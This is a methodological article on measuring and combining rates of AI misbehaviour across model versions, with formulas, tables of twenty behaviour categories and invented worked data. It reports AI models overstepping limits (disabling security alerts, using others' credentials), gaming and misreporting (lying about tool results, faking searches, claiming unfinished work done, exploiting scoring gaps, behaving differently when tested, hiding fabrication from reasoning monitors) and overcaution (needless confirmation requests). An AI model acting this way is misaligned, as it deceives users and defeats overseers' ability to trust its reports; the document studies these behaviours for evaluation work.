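# Combining many noisy behaviour measurements to detect changes in deployed AI models

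## What a summary of many behaviour measurements is for

Developers and outside auditors of large language models count how often a model shows each kind of misbehaviour. Comparing two versions of a model therefore produces a list of changes, some up and some down. A summary indicator combines those changes into one number. Most of the statistical methods behind such indicators are old, and price indices and pooled analyses of medical trials use similar arithmetic. Researchers have only recently applied these methods to language models, and have tested only parts of them there.

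A summary number can help a developer decide whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one before replacing it. It can also help a company check its suspicion that a model it uses over the internet has changed while keeping the same name. That suspicion can be reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

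In either situation, many rates will usually have changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. Between the deployments of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Someone then has to judge whether the new model behaves differently overall.

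### Terms and notation

A *behaviour category* is one kind of conduct that evaluators count separately. Williams and colleagues use 20 categories, which include disallowed content, such as sexual content, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The *rate* of a category is the share of a model's graded replies that show the behaviour. In one category, "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate for GPT-5.4 in real use was 35.2 per 100,000 graded replies.

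A *grader* is the fixed procedure that decides whether a reply shows the behaviour. Here the grader was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, which had a written prompt for each category and labelled only the last reply in each conversation. A different grader would have given different rates.

Here, a *version* means the trained model together with the standing instructions and settings under which people use it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) treats both retraining and a change of prompt as interventions that turn one version into the next. In its hypothetical example, a medical assistant advises users to seek immediate help in 85% of urgent cases. Extra training on medical facts raises that figure to 90%, while a change of prompt instead lowers it to 20%. The paper calls a change a behavioural shift if it exceeds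 a threshold chosen by the evaluator. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the fall to 20% counts as a shift.

The *summary indicator* is one number that an evaluator computes from the changes in many categories. To write it down, let there be $K$ categories, numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$, and let $p_k^{\text{old}}$ and $p_k^{\text{new}}$ be the rates of category $k$ in the old and the new version. The *log ratio* of the category is

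$$d_k = \ln \frac{p_k^{\text{new}}}{p_k^{\text{old}}}.$$

It is zero when nothing has changed, $+0.69$ when the rate has doubled and $-0.69$ when it has halved. Close to zero it nearly equals the proportional change (a log ratio of 0.10 is a rise of 10.5%). Each category has a weight $w_k$, which is never negative, and the weights sum to one. The indicator in its basic form is

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, d_k .$$

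With equal weights, $w_k = 1/K$, this is the plain average of the log ratios. Usually the $w_k$ are *importance weights*, which express how severe or relevant each behaviour is. These differ from *traffic weights*, which are the shares of use that fall to each kind of task. The true rates are unknown and must be estimated from sample counts. A hat marks an estimate, so $\hat d_k$ is the measured log ratio. Its standard error $s_k$ is the typical size of its chance error, and the *z-score* $\hat d_k / s_k$ is the measured change in units of that error.

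### Where the rates come from

*How we measure alignment*, a post OpenAI published in December 2026, describes how the company divides this work (alignment here means that a model behaves as its makers intend). One part is fixed tests, which are sets of tasks with defined criteria. The company often builds these after it identifies a failure, then tracks the results across generations of models. The tests check, among other things, whether agents get around explicit restrictions, hide from users the obstacles that stopped a task, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

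OpenAI also monitors models during training and while its own staff use them. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications too. Finally, OpenAI gives AI auditors a large computing budget to alter tasks and environments and look for ways to make a model misbehave. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

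Adversarial search finds individual problems but does not give a usable rate, because an auditor that keeps changing the task until something goes wrong has no sensible denominator. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report on the post, also notes that the results do not show how often the problems occur in real work. The results can still contribute to a summary indicator indirectly, because OpenAI builds fixed tests for gaps that the auditors expose, and each test can add a new category to the indicator.

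Fixed tests give rates, but on tasks chosen for their difficulty. Outsiders can also run them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a public tracker by the startup Gray Swan with 17 indicators for models from many developers. One indicator measures how often a model exploits gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task, and its rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are clear without a summary, but neighbouring versions of one model are harder to compare.

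Monitoring real use gives the rates that matter most, but they are the hardest to compare. OpenAI warns that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. It partly addresses this by giving different models the same *prefixes* (conversations up to and including a user's message) and having each model write the next reply.

### Why one number, and what it hides

Suppose that nothing has changed between two versions of a model, and that an evaluator tests each of twenty categories separately at the 5% level, so that each test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. On average, one category will raise an alarm. If the chance errors in the categories are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%. False alarms are equally likely to point up or down, so a critic looking for a category where the new version seems worse has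 about a 40% chance of finding one, as does a salesman looking for one where it seems better. Agreeing beforehand on a formula that combines the categories prevents both from picking the result that suits them.

Separate tests can also miss a real change. If a new version is five points worse on each of twenty behaviours, none has shifted by the ten-point threshold of Ciaperoni and colleagues, yet most people would want to know about the decline. Together, many small changes in the same direction are evidence of a real change, even when each is unremarkable by itself, and averaging combines that evidence.

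Opposite changes can cancel out in the summary. If one rate doubles and another halves, their log ratios are $+0.69$ and $-0.69$, and with equal weights they add nothing to $S$. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer thezvi reviewed OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 and noted that the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often, but fabricated tool results and presented partial answers as complete much less often. He called this "a wash overall". That may be right as an average, but the model got better for users who rely on tool results and worse for users who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. An indicator near zero can mean either no change or large changes that offset each other, so it should always be reported with the list of categories behind it.

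### Three causes of a moved number

A measured rate depends on the model, on what users ask and on the measuring procedure. Any of these can move it.

The evaluator is looking for movement caused by a change in *the model*. Retraining is the obvious example, but editing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also counts, since it makes a new version.

*The traffic* may have changed instead, for example because students came back in September or a new tool attracted people with riskier requests. If the model misbehaves more on some requests than on others, this *mix shift* changes its overall rate of misbehaviour even though it answers each request exactly as before. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in rates within a single deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. The change of deployment mattered more only among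 the largest movements, above the 75th percentile. Some of the variation within deployments was probably due to version changes rather than users, because OpenAI also updated system prompts during those deployments, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

*The measuring procedure* is the least interesting cause of a change in scores, and it is easy to overlook. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, to correct a misconfiguration. An outsider tracking the published figures would have seen a change caused entirely by the correction.

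Freezing the grader removes much of this problem, but a frozen grader can still make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. OpenAI suspected this had happened with GPT-5.5, according to thezvi, who was unconvinced and argued that a laboratory must assume the worst case until it has investigated the flaws in its own test. That rule seems sensible for release decisions, but it is a poor one for estimating how much behaviour has changed, because it counts possible grader errors as changes in the model.

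Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about how they will be judged respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, which is fairly encouraging for comparisons between versions. If a test distorts both versions' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels in the log ratio. It does not cancel when the newer version is better at spotting tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

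The remedy is to have both versions answer the same prefixes and have the same grader judge the replies under the same conditions. Then neither a change of users nor a new grading rule can explain a difference between the versions. The remaining possible explanations are the model, chance, and any way in which the test or the grader treats the two versions unequally.

### Broad and concentrated shifts

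A real change in the model can still take different shapes. In a *broad shift* many categories move in the same direction, often by a little. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) contains an example: in a simulation based on 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. (This is the same GPT-5.5 whose changes looked like a wash on ordinary user traffic, so the shape of a shift can depend on the traffic on which one measures it.)

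In a *concentrated shift*, one or a few categories change and the rest stay the same. For example, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are a milder case. They performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, as thezvi reports from OpenAI's summary, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

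No single summary is best at detecting both broad and concentrated changes, and an invented example shows how large the difference can be. It has twenty categories with equal weights and independent errors, and each log ratio has a standard error of 0.2. In the broad case, every true log ratio is 0.12, a rise of about 13%. In the concentrated case, one true log ratio is 0.80, so the rate more than doubles, and the other nineteen are zero. One evaluator tests the average. Another tests the largest single change and requires a z-score beyond 3.02 in either direction, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm across the twenty categories at about 5%.

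| Invented example, $K = 20$ | Chance that the average raises an alarm | Chance that the largest single change raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Broad shift: all twenty log ratios at 0.12 | 77% | 15% |
| Concentrated shift: one log ratio at 0.80, the rest at zero | 15% | 84% |

The average detects the broad shift well because independent errors partly cancel, which reduces its standard error to $0.2/\sqrt{20}$, about 0.045. It detects the concentrated shift poorly because it divides the one large change by twenty. A *robust* summary, which is designed so that a few extreme values cannot move it far, detects the concentrated shift even less well. The median of the twenty changes would hardly move if one category doubled. Robustness helps when the extreme value comes from a broken grader or a handful of counts, but it also dampens a real and alarming change in one behaviour. An evaluator who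 adopts a robust indicator therefore needs to monitor the individual categories separately.

### The steps of the task

The evaluator works in a fixed order, first measuring each rate for both versions on the same prefixes and with the same grader. They then convert the changes to log ratios and estimate the noise, partly by comparing a version with itself (a *null test*), where any apparent change must be noise. Next, they combine the log ratios into an indicator that a few outliers cannot dominate. The importance weights are chosen before they see the results, and they check periodically that the weights still suit the way the model is used. They then set the level at which the indicator, or any single category, raises an alarm. When there is an alarm, they find out which categories changed, and then whether the cause was the model, the traffic or the measuring procedure.

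## Measuring how often each behaviour occurs

Every rate in a summary indicator comes from counting replies, so the evaluator first has to choose which conversations to use. They can count misbehaviour in *live traffic*, the conversations users are having with the deployed model. They can run a fixed set of test prompts on every version. Or they can take conversations that users had with the old version and have the new version write the next reply, a method OpenAI calls *deployment simulation*. These methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a behaviour has become more common.

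### Live traffic and fixed prompts

Live traffic shows the misbehaviour that users encounter, including kinds nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures surface only once a model faces the full range of real use. But almost everything in live traffic, including users, tools and system prompts, changes while the evaluator is counting. The evaluator also can't start counting until the model is released.

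The live rates that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured in ChatGPT also cover only part of its traffic. The team used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). Their rates describe ordinary consumer chat and may not hold for a law firm that uploads contracts.

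With a fixed set of prompts, every model version answers the same messages, so differences between users don't affect the comparison. The set can also reveal rare and severe behaviours that a random sample of traffic would almost never contain. But the prompts look little like ordinary use. OpenAI's usual set, which it calls Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant prompts, about 150 times the rate of 0.039% in live replies.

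This gap is probably not constant, so it is unlikely to cancel in the log ratio. Prompts collected from an old model's failures are hard for that model, and a successor can look better merely because it fails on different prompts. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score worse than Astra on a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

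A fixed set of prompts can also stop registering change. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, but their live rates of extremist content were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively.

Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts of its own work as real use or as an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Prompts taken from real conversations, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, should be harder to recognise as tests than hand-written scenarios.

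### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation keeps the user's side constant, as a fixed test does, but draws it at random from real use. It has five steps.

1. The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Each conversation up to the chosen message becomes a prefix, and the evaluator discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
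3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list of categories and freezes a grader for each category. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast of the live rate.
5. After release, the evaluator runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model and reports how far off the forecasts were.

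Let $r_k(X \to Y)$ be the rate of category $k$ when model $X$ answers prefixes from the deployment of model $Y$, and let $r_k(X)$ be the rate of category $k$ in the live deployment of $X$. The forecast uses $r_k(\text{new} \to \text{old})$ to estimate $r_k(\text{new})$. It covers only one reply per conversation, so it cannot capture how a user and a model might influence each other over many turns. In preliminary experiments the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

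A comparison of two versions is better if the old model also answers its own prefixes again, so that both rates are simulated. For harassment, GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0 per 100,000 replies, but its simulated rate was only 37.6. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Comparing this with GPT-5.2's *live* rate gives a log ratio of $-0.43$, a fall of a third, most of which is an artefact of the simulation. Comparing it with GPT-5.2's *simulated* rate gives $-0.03$. The live rate actually rose to 63.4 with GPT-5.4, a log ratio of $+0.12$, so both comparisons have the wrong sign, but the second error is much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated rates with each other for this reason.

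### The data and the twenty categories

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments, and 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4. The team ran its GPT-5 Thinking graders at high reasoning effort and froze their prompts before measuring. Here are all twenty categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. (The GPT-5.2 column includes a slight smoothing, which is why extremism appears as 0.9 and not 0.8.)

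| Category | What the grader counts | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Stating as true what the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or partial information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
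| Lying about tools | Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims background work | Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
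| Evaluation awareness | Reasoning that states it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Abuse or threats outside the hate category | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Help with violent harm or related crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | Abuse of protected groups | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Help with other illegal conduct | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
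| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence on the model | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violence | Disallowed graphic depictions of violence or injury | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual minors | Disallowed sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
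| Extremism | Praise, propaganda or help for extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The most common category is well over a hundred times as common as the rarest. Four categories (fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools) account for 72% of all flags on GPT-5.4, so adding up the rates would mostly measure those four. Counts for the rarest categories are tiny, since a rate of 5 per 100,000 comes to ten replies in a sample of 200,000.

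### What the forecasts got right

The team checked whether the simulation got the direction of change right, and compared it with an older test, Challenging Prompts. The comparison pools three version changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and covers only disallowed content because Challenging Prompts has no prompts for the other categories. In 13 cases, the live rate of a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test showed no change and the team scored it as wrong. Across all tracked categories, including misaligned actions, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes of at least that size.

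The advantage disappears on smaller changes. Across all 27 cases for disallowed content, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the older test, Challenging Prompts, in 16. Without the large changes, 14 cases remain, of which the simulation got 8 right and Challenging Prompts 9, about what chance would give. The live rates used as the answer key are also noisy, so not all of the errors are due to the simulation. In one of the 14 cases, the live rate of self-harm content only went from 5.6 to 5.5. Still, a broad shift consists largely of small changes, and there is no evidence here that the simulation gets their direction right in individual categories.

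The sizes of the forecasts look better. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and live rates was 0.91 on a log scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, the categories differ so much in frequency that knowing only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would be enough to get most of that correlation.

### What they got wrong

The forecast for GPT-5.4 is the strictest test because the team registered its forecasts before seeing the results. It registered its hypotheses and first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

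The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that every category keeps its previous live rate. The results did not support this ($p = 0.66$). Each forecast's score measures how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better than the simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This offers limited reassurance, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories that changed, and nobody knows before release which ones will.

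The average also depended on very few categories. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Correcting that number shifted the average from favouring the simulation to favouring the lazy forecast, and raised the $p$-value from 0.20 to 0.66. This sensitivity is a strong reason to use a robust average, which later sections discuss.

In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation did better than rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.047$). Here too, the team corrected an error after seeing the results, and it does not present the comparison as confirmation.

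The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and a live rate of 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's live rate was 11.0, so an evaluator relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by 85%, but it roughly tripled.

To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. The forecast error then splits into two parts:

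$$
\ln\frac{r_k(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_k(5.4)} \;=\; \ln\frac{r_k(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_k(5.4 \to 5.4)} \;+\; \ln\frac{r_k(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_k(5.4)} .
$$

The first term on the right is the error from using old prefixes, and the second is the error from the simulated environment. They can have opposite signs and partly cancel. The simulated environment was the main source of error for calculator hacking, as it was for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the product's, and they have since fixed this.

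Tools are harder to handle because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and a model under test should not be free to act on live systems. For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services. A separate model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell the difference.

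Tool errors affect how realistic a simulation is. A reply under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that these errors lead models to reason about whether they are in a test, and that simulations without invented tool responses have fewer of them. Williams and colleagues also write that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation in which every tool works may underestimate how often that behaviour occurs.

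By July 2026 OpenAI was using the method to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-5.5's conversations. It reported a median error of 1.2, but this figure includes only the error due to the environment, so it is not evidence of an improvement on the earlier 1.5. OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had since changed too much for the live rates to be comparable.

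### Variation within one deployment

The paper's most important result for a summary indicator is that the median category's live rate varied more within one deployment than between adjacent deployments. Variation between deployments was larger only above the 75th percentile. Williams and colleagues computed each category's rate week by week, dropping weeks with unusually small samples, and expressed the changes as factors. They excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered only two weeks.

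If an evaluator compares live traffic from the last weeks of an old version with the first weeks of a new one, the result for a typical category may depend more on which weeks they chose than on the model. The median change across categories would be especially vulnerable to this, because it reflects the typical category and is little affected by the large changes, where the effect of the new model is clearest. This is another reason to compute the summary from replies to shared prefixes, and to use live traffic mainly to watch individual categories for large jumps.

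The researchers caution that some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompts during the deployment. With a log of when each prompt changed, an evaluator could split a deployment into its actual versions. Chance will also have contributed. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations cover about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in fewer than three conversations a week on average.

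Taken at face value, the result also favours recent prefixes over a long historical sample. The team used the long sample but later thought recent prefixes might have been better.

### Options for outsiders

Private conversations are the best source of prefixes, but only the developer has them. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 of its prefixes. The resulting rates differed from live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to tell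 neighbouring versions apart.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents and tools than in the rest. Those six include all four of the most common categories in the table above. The larger errors are not surprising, because the WildChat conversations are old and short (about two thirds have at most two user messages). Still, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in deployment.

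Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They then tested 15 models from four laboratories on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that appear in both, the resulting ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, on 53 of 55 pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking may grade other OpenAI models too leniently. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

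A much cheaper option is a small set of fixed public prompts. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran several such sets on models from many companies. The conversational sets cost a median of three cents per model, and a test of coding agents cost about two dollars per configuration. When a prompt allowed only yes or no, he scored the answer by exact text match. For free replies, language models applied a list of codes he drew up from a sample of transcripts, and he checked their coding against a human's. The coding agents worked in an environment that recorded what they did, so he could compare their actions with their reports.

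In one set, the model is asked to choose between two defensible options, once in neutral wording and once with "right?" at the end. Over successive GPT releases, adding "right?" went from raising agreement by 4 points to lowering it by 28, a change anyone could have tracked for very little money. But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral wording in all 45 models. The test measures the effect of a particular phrase, which is not enough to establish a model's general tendency to flatter.

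Frozen public prompts can also end up in training data, so Parikh recommends running fresh ones alongside them. Small prompt sets are suitable only for measuring common behaviours. At GPT-5.4's rate in deployment, for example, calculator hacking would appear in about one in 2,800 replies.

### Choosing and freezing categories and graders

The choice of categories affects the indicator even if behaviour stays the same. OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment in the GPT-5.6 card because they overlapped. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the live rates of these categories had log ratios of $0.78$ and $0.12$. If we ignore replies that belong to both, the merged category has a log ratio of $0.33$. In an equally weighted average, the separate categories would together contribute $0.90/20 = 0.045$, while the merged one would contribute $0.33/19 = 0.017$. Merging overlapping categories is sensible,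 but the evaluator should do it before seeing the results and then recompute the old comparisons.

Before freezing a grader, one should compare its judgements with a person's on replies that weren't used to write its instructions. Parikh reports agreement of 0.80 to 0.87 for the codes behind his findings on how models behave under social pressure, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exception, which an average over all codes would have hidden, was the code for models citing their own nature or rules, at 0.54.

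Evaluators have to freeze more than the grader's prompt. The model behind the grader, its reasoning effort and what it may read all affect the count, as do the settings of the model under test. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest available reasoning setting because most use happens at that setting. An evaluator who tested one version at that setting and the next at a higher one could not tell whether a difference came from the model or the setting. The software around an agent also affects the count. Parikh found that Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies in Google's own command-line tool, and in six of six in another program.

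Sooner or later some part of the test has to change, and the evaluator should then rerun it on every model version instead of reusing old scores. On prompts about sexual content involving minors, the GPT-5.4 card gave failure rates of 0.9% for GPT-5.2 and 3.4% for GPT-5.4, so the newer model looked worse. The GPT-5.6 card gives 5.2% for GPT-5.2 and 3.4% for GPT-5.4, which makes GPT-5.4 look better. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi complains that many of that card's measurements are incompatible with earlier ones.

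A frozen list will also miss new behaviours, which is why the audit in step 3 matters. Williams and colleagues calculate that with 700,000 conversations they would probably catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind that appears ten or more times, and the only evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. When the audit finds a new category, the evaluator can add a log ratio for it to the indicator only after grading stored replies from the old version for that category.

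A grader that depends on the model's written reasoning can become less reliable even if the grader itself is frozen. The grader for fabricated facts, for example, flags a reply when the reasoning shows that the model believed the claim was untrue. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A lower rate of fabricated facts for Astra could therefore mean that it fabricates less often, or only that its reasoning reveals fabrication less often. It would be prudent to mark the categories whose graders read the reasoning, and to compute the indicator with and without them.

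## Putting the changes on one scale and estimating their noise

Once both versions have answered the same prefixes, the evaluator has two counts for each category. Subtracting one rate from the other works well enough for a single category, but averaging these differences over many categories does not. For example, if two behaviours have rates of 1 and 200 per 100,000 replies, tripling the first and increasing the second by 1% both add 2 per 100,000. An average of raw differences gives these two changes equal weight.

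Chance makes this worse, because a count of rare events typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of the count. With 100,000 replies per version, the difference between two versions' counts is therefore off by about 20 for the common category, where counts are near 200, and by about 1.4 for the rare one, where they are near 1. The noise from the common category would hide any plausible change in the rare one.

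Percentage changes put the categories on a common scale, but they give more weight to a rise than to an equivalent fall. If one rate doubles and another halves, the percentage changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, while the log ratios average to zero. Swapping the two versions changes only the sign of a log ratio.

### The standard error of a log ratio

Suppose the grader flags $x_{\text{old}}$ of the old version's $n_{\text{old}}$ replies and $x_{\text{new}}$ of the new version's $n_{\text{new}}$. The measured log ratio is

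$$\hat d = \ln\frac{x_{\text{new}}/n_{\text{new}}}{x_{\text{old}}/n_{\text{old}}} .$$

If replies are independent and each shows the behaviour with a small probability $p$, a count has variance $np(1-p)$. That is almost exactly $np$, which the count $x$ itself estimates, so the count's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{x}$. The slope of the logarithm at $x$ is $1/x$, so an error of $\sqrt{x}$ in the count becomes an error of about $\sqrt{x}/x = 1/\sqrt{x}$ in its logarithm, with variance $1/x$. The chance errors of the two versions are independent, so their variances add:

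$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{x_{\text{new}}}}, \qquad z = \frac{\hat d}{s}.$$

Statisticians call this way of carrying an error through a function the delta method. The formula for $s$ doesn't include the number of replies, because 100 flags give the same relative precision whether they came from 100,000 replies or a million. The smaller count has more effect on $s$. With 10 flags in one version and 400 in the other, $s$ is 0.320, and an unlimited number of flags in the second version would only lower it to 0.316.

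The formula fails when a count is zero, since the logarithm of zero does not exist. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the rate $x/n$ by

$$\frac{x + \tfrac12}{n + 1}.$$

They add a half to every count before taking ratios, including the counts that are not zero. The half comes from a standard Bayesian starting assumption about an unknown proportion. One can also add a half to each count when computing the standard error. If a behaviour goes from no flags to three in samples of 100,000, the smoothed log ratio is $\ln(3.5/0.5) = 1.95$, an apparent sevenfold rise. The standard error of the log ratio is 1.51, so the z-score is only 1.3.

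Smoothing can also create a difference where none was observed if the samples are unequal in size. Suppose neither version ever shows the behaviour, in 200,000 replies from the old one and 700,000 from the new. The log ratio of the smoothed rates is still $-1.25$. Its standard error is 2, so the difference is within the noise, but an average that ignores standard errors would count it as a real change. Using samples of equal size avoids the problem.

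### An invented data set

The following data are invented. They cover ten behaviour categories and include 100,000 graded replies from each version. OpenAI's test with public conversations was about this size but had 19 categories.

In case A, nine categories become somewhat more common and category 10 appears to fall by 80%, but only because its grader broke and stopped detecting most instances of the behaviour. In case B, nine counts stay exactly the same and the behaviour in category 10 really does triple.

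| Invented category | Old count | Case A: new count | Log ratio | Standard error | z-score | Case B: new count | Log ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 92 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 236 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 61 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
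| 6 | 150 | 177 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 60 | 75 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 | 33 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 120 | 138 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 35 | 7 | −1.61 | 0.41 | −3.9 | 105 | 1.10 | 5.6 |

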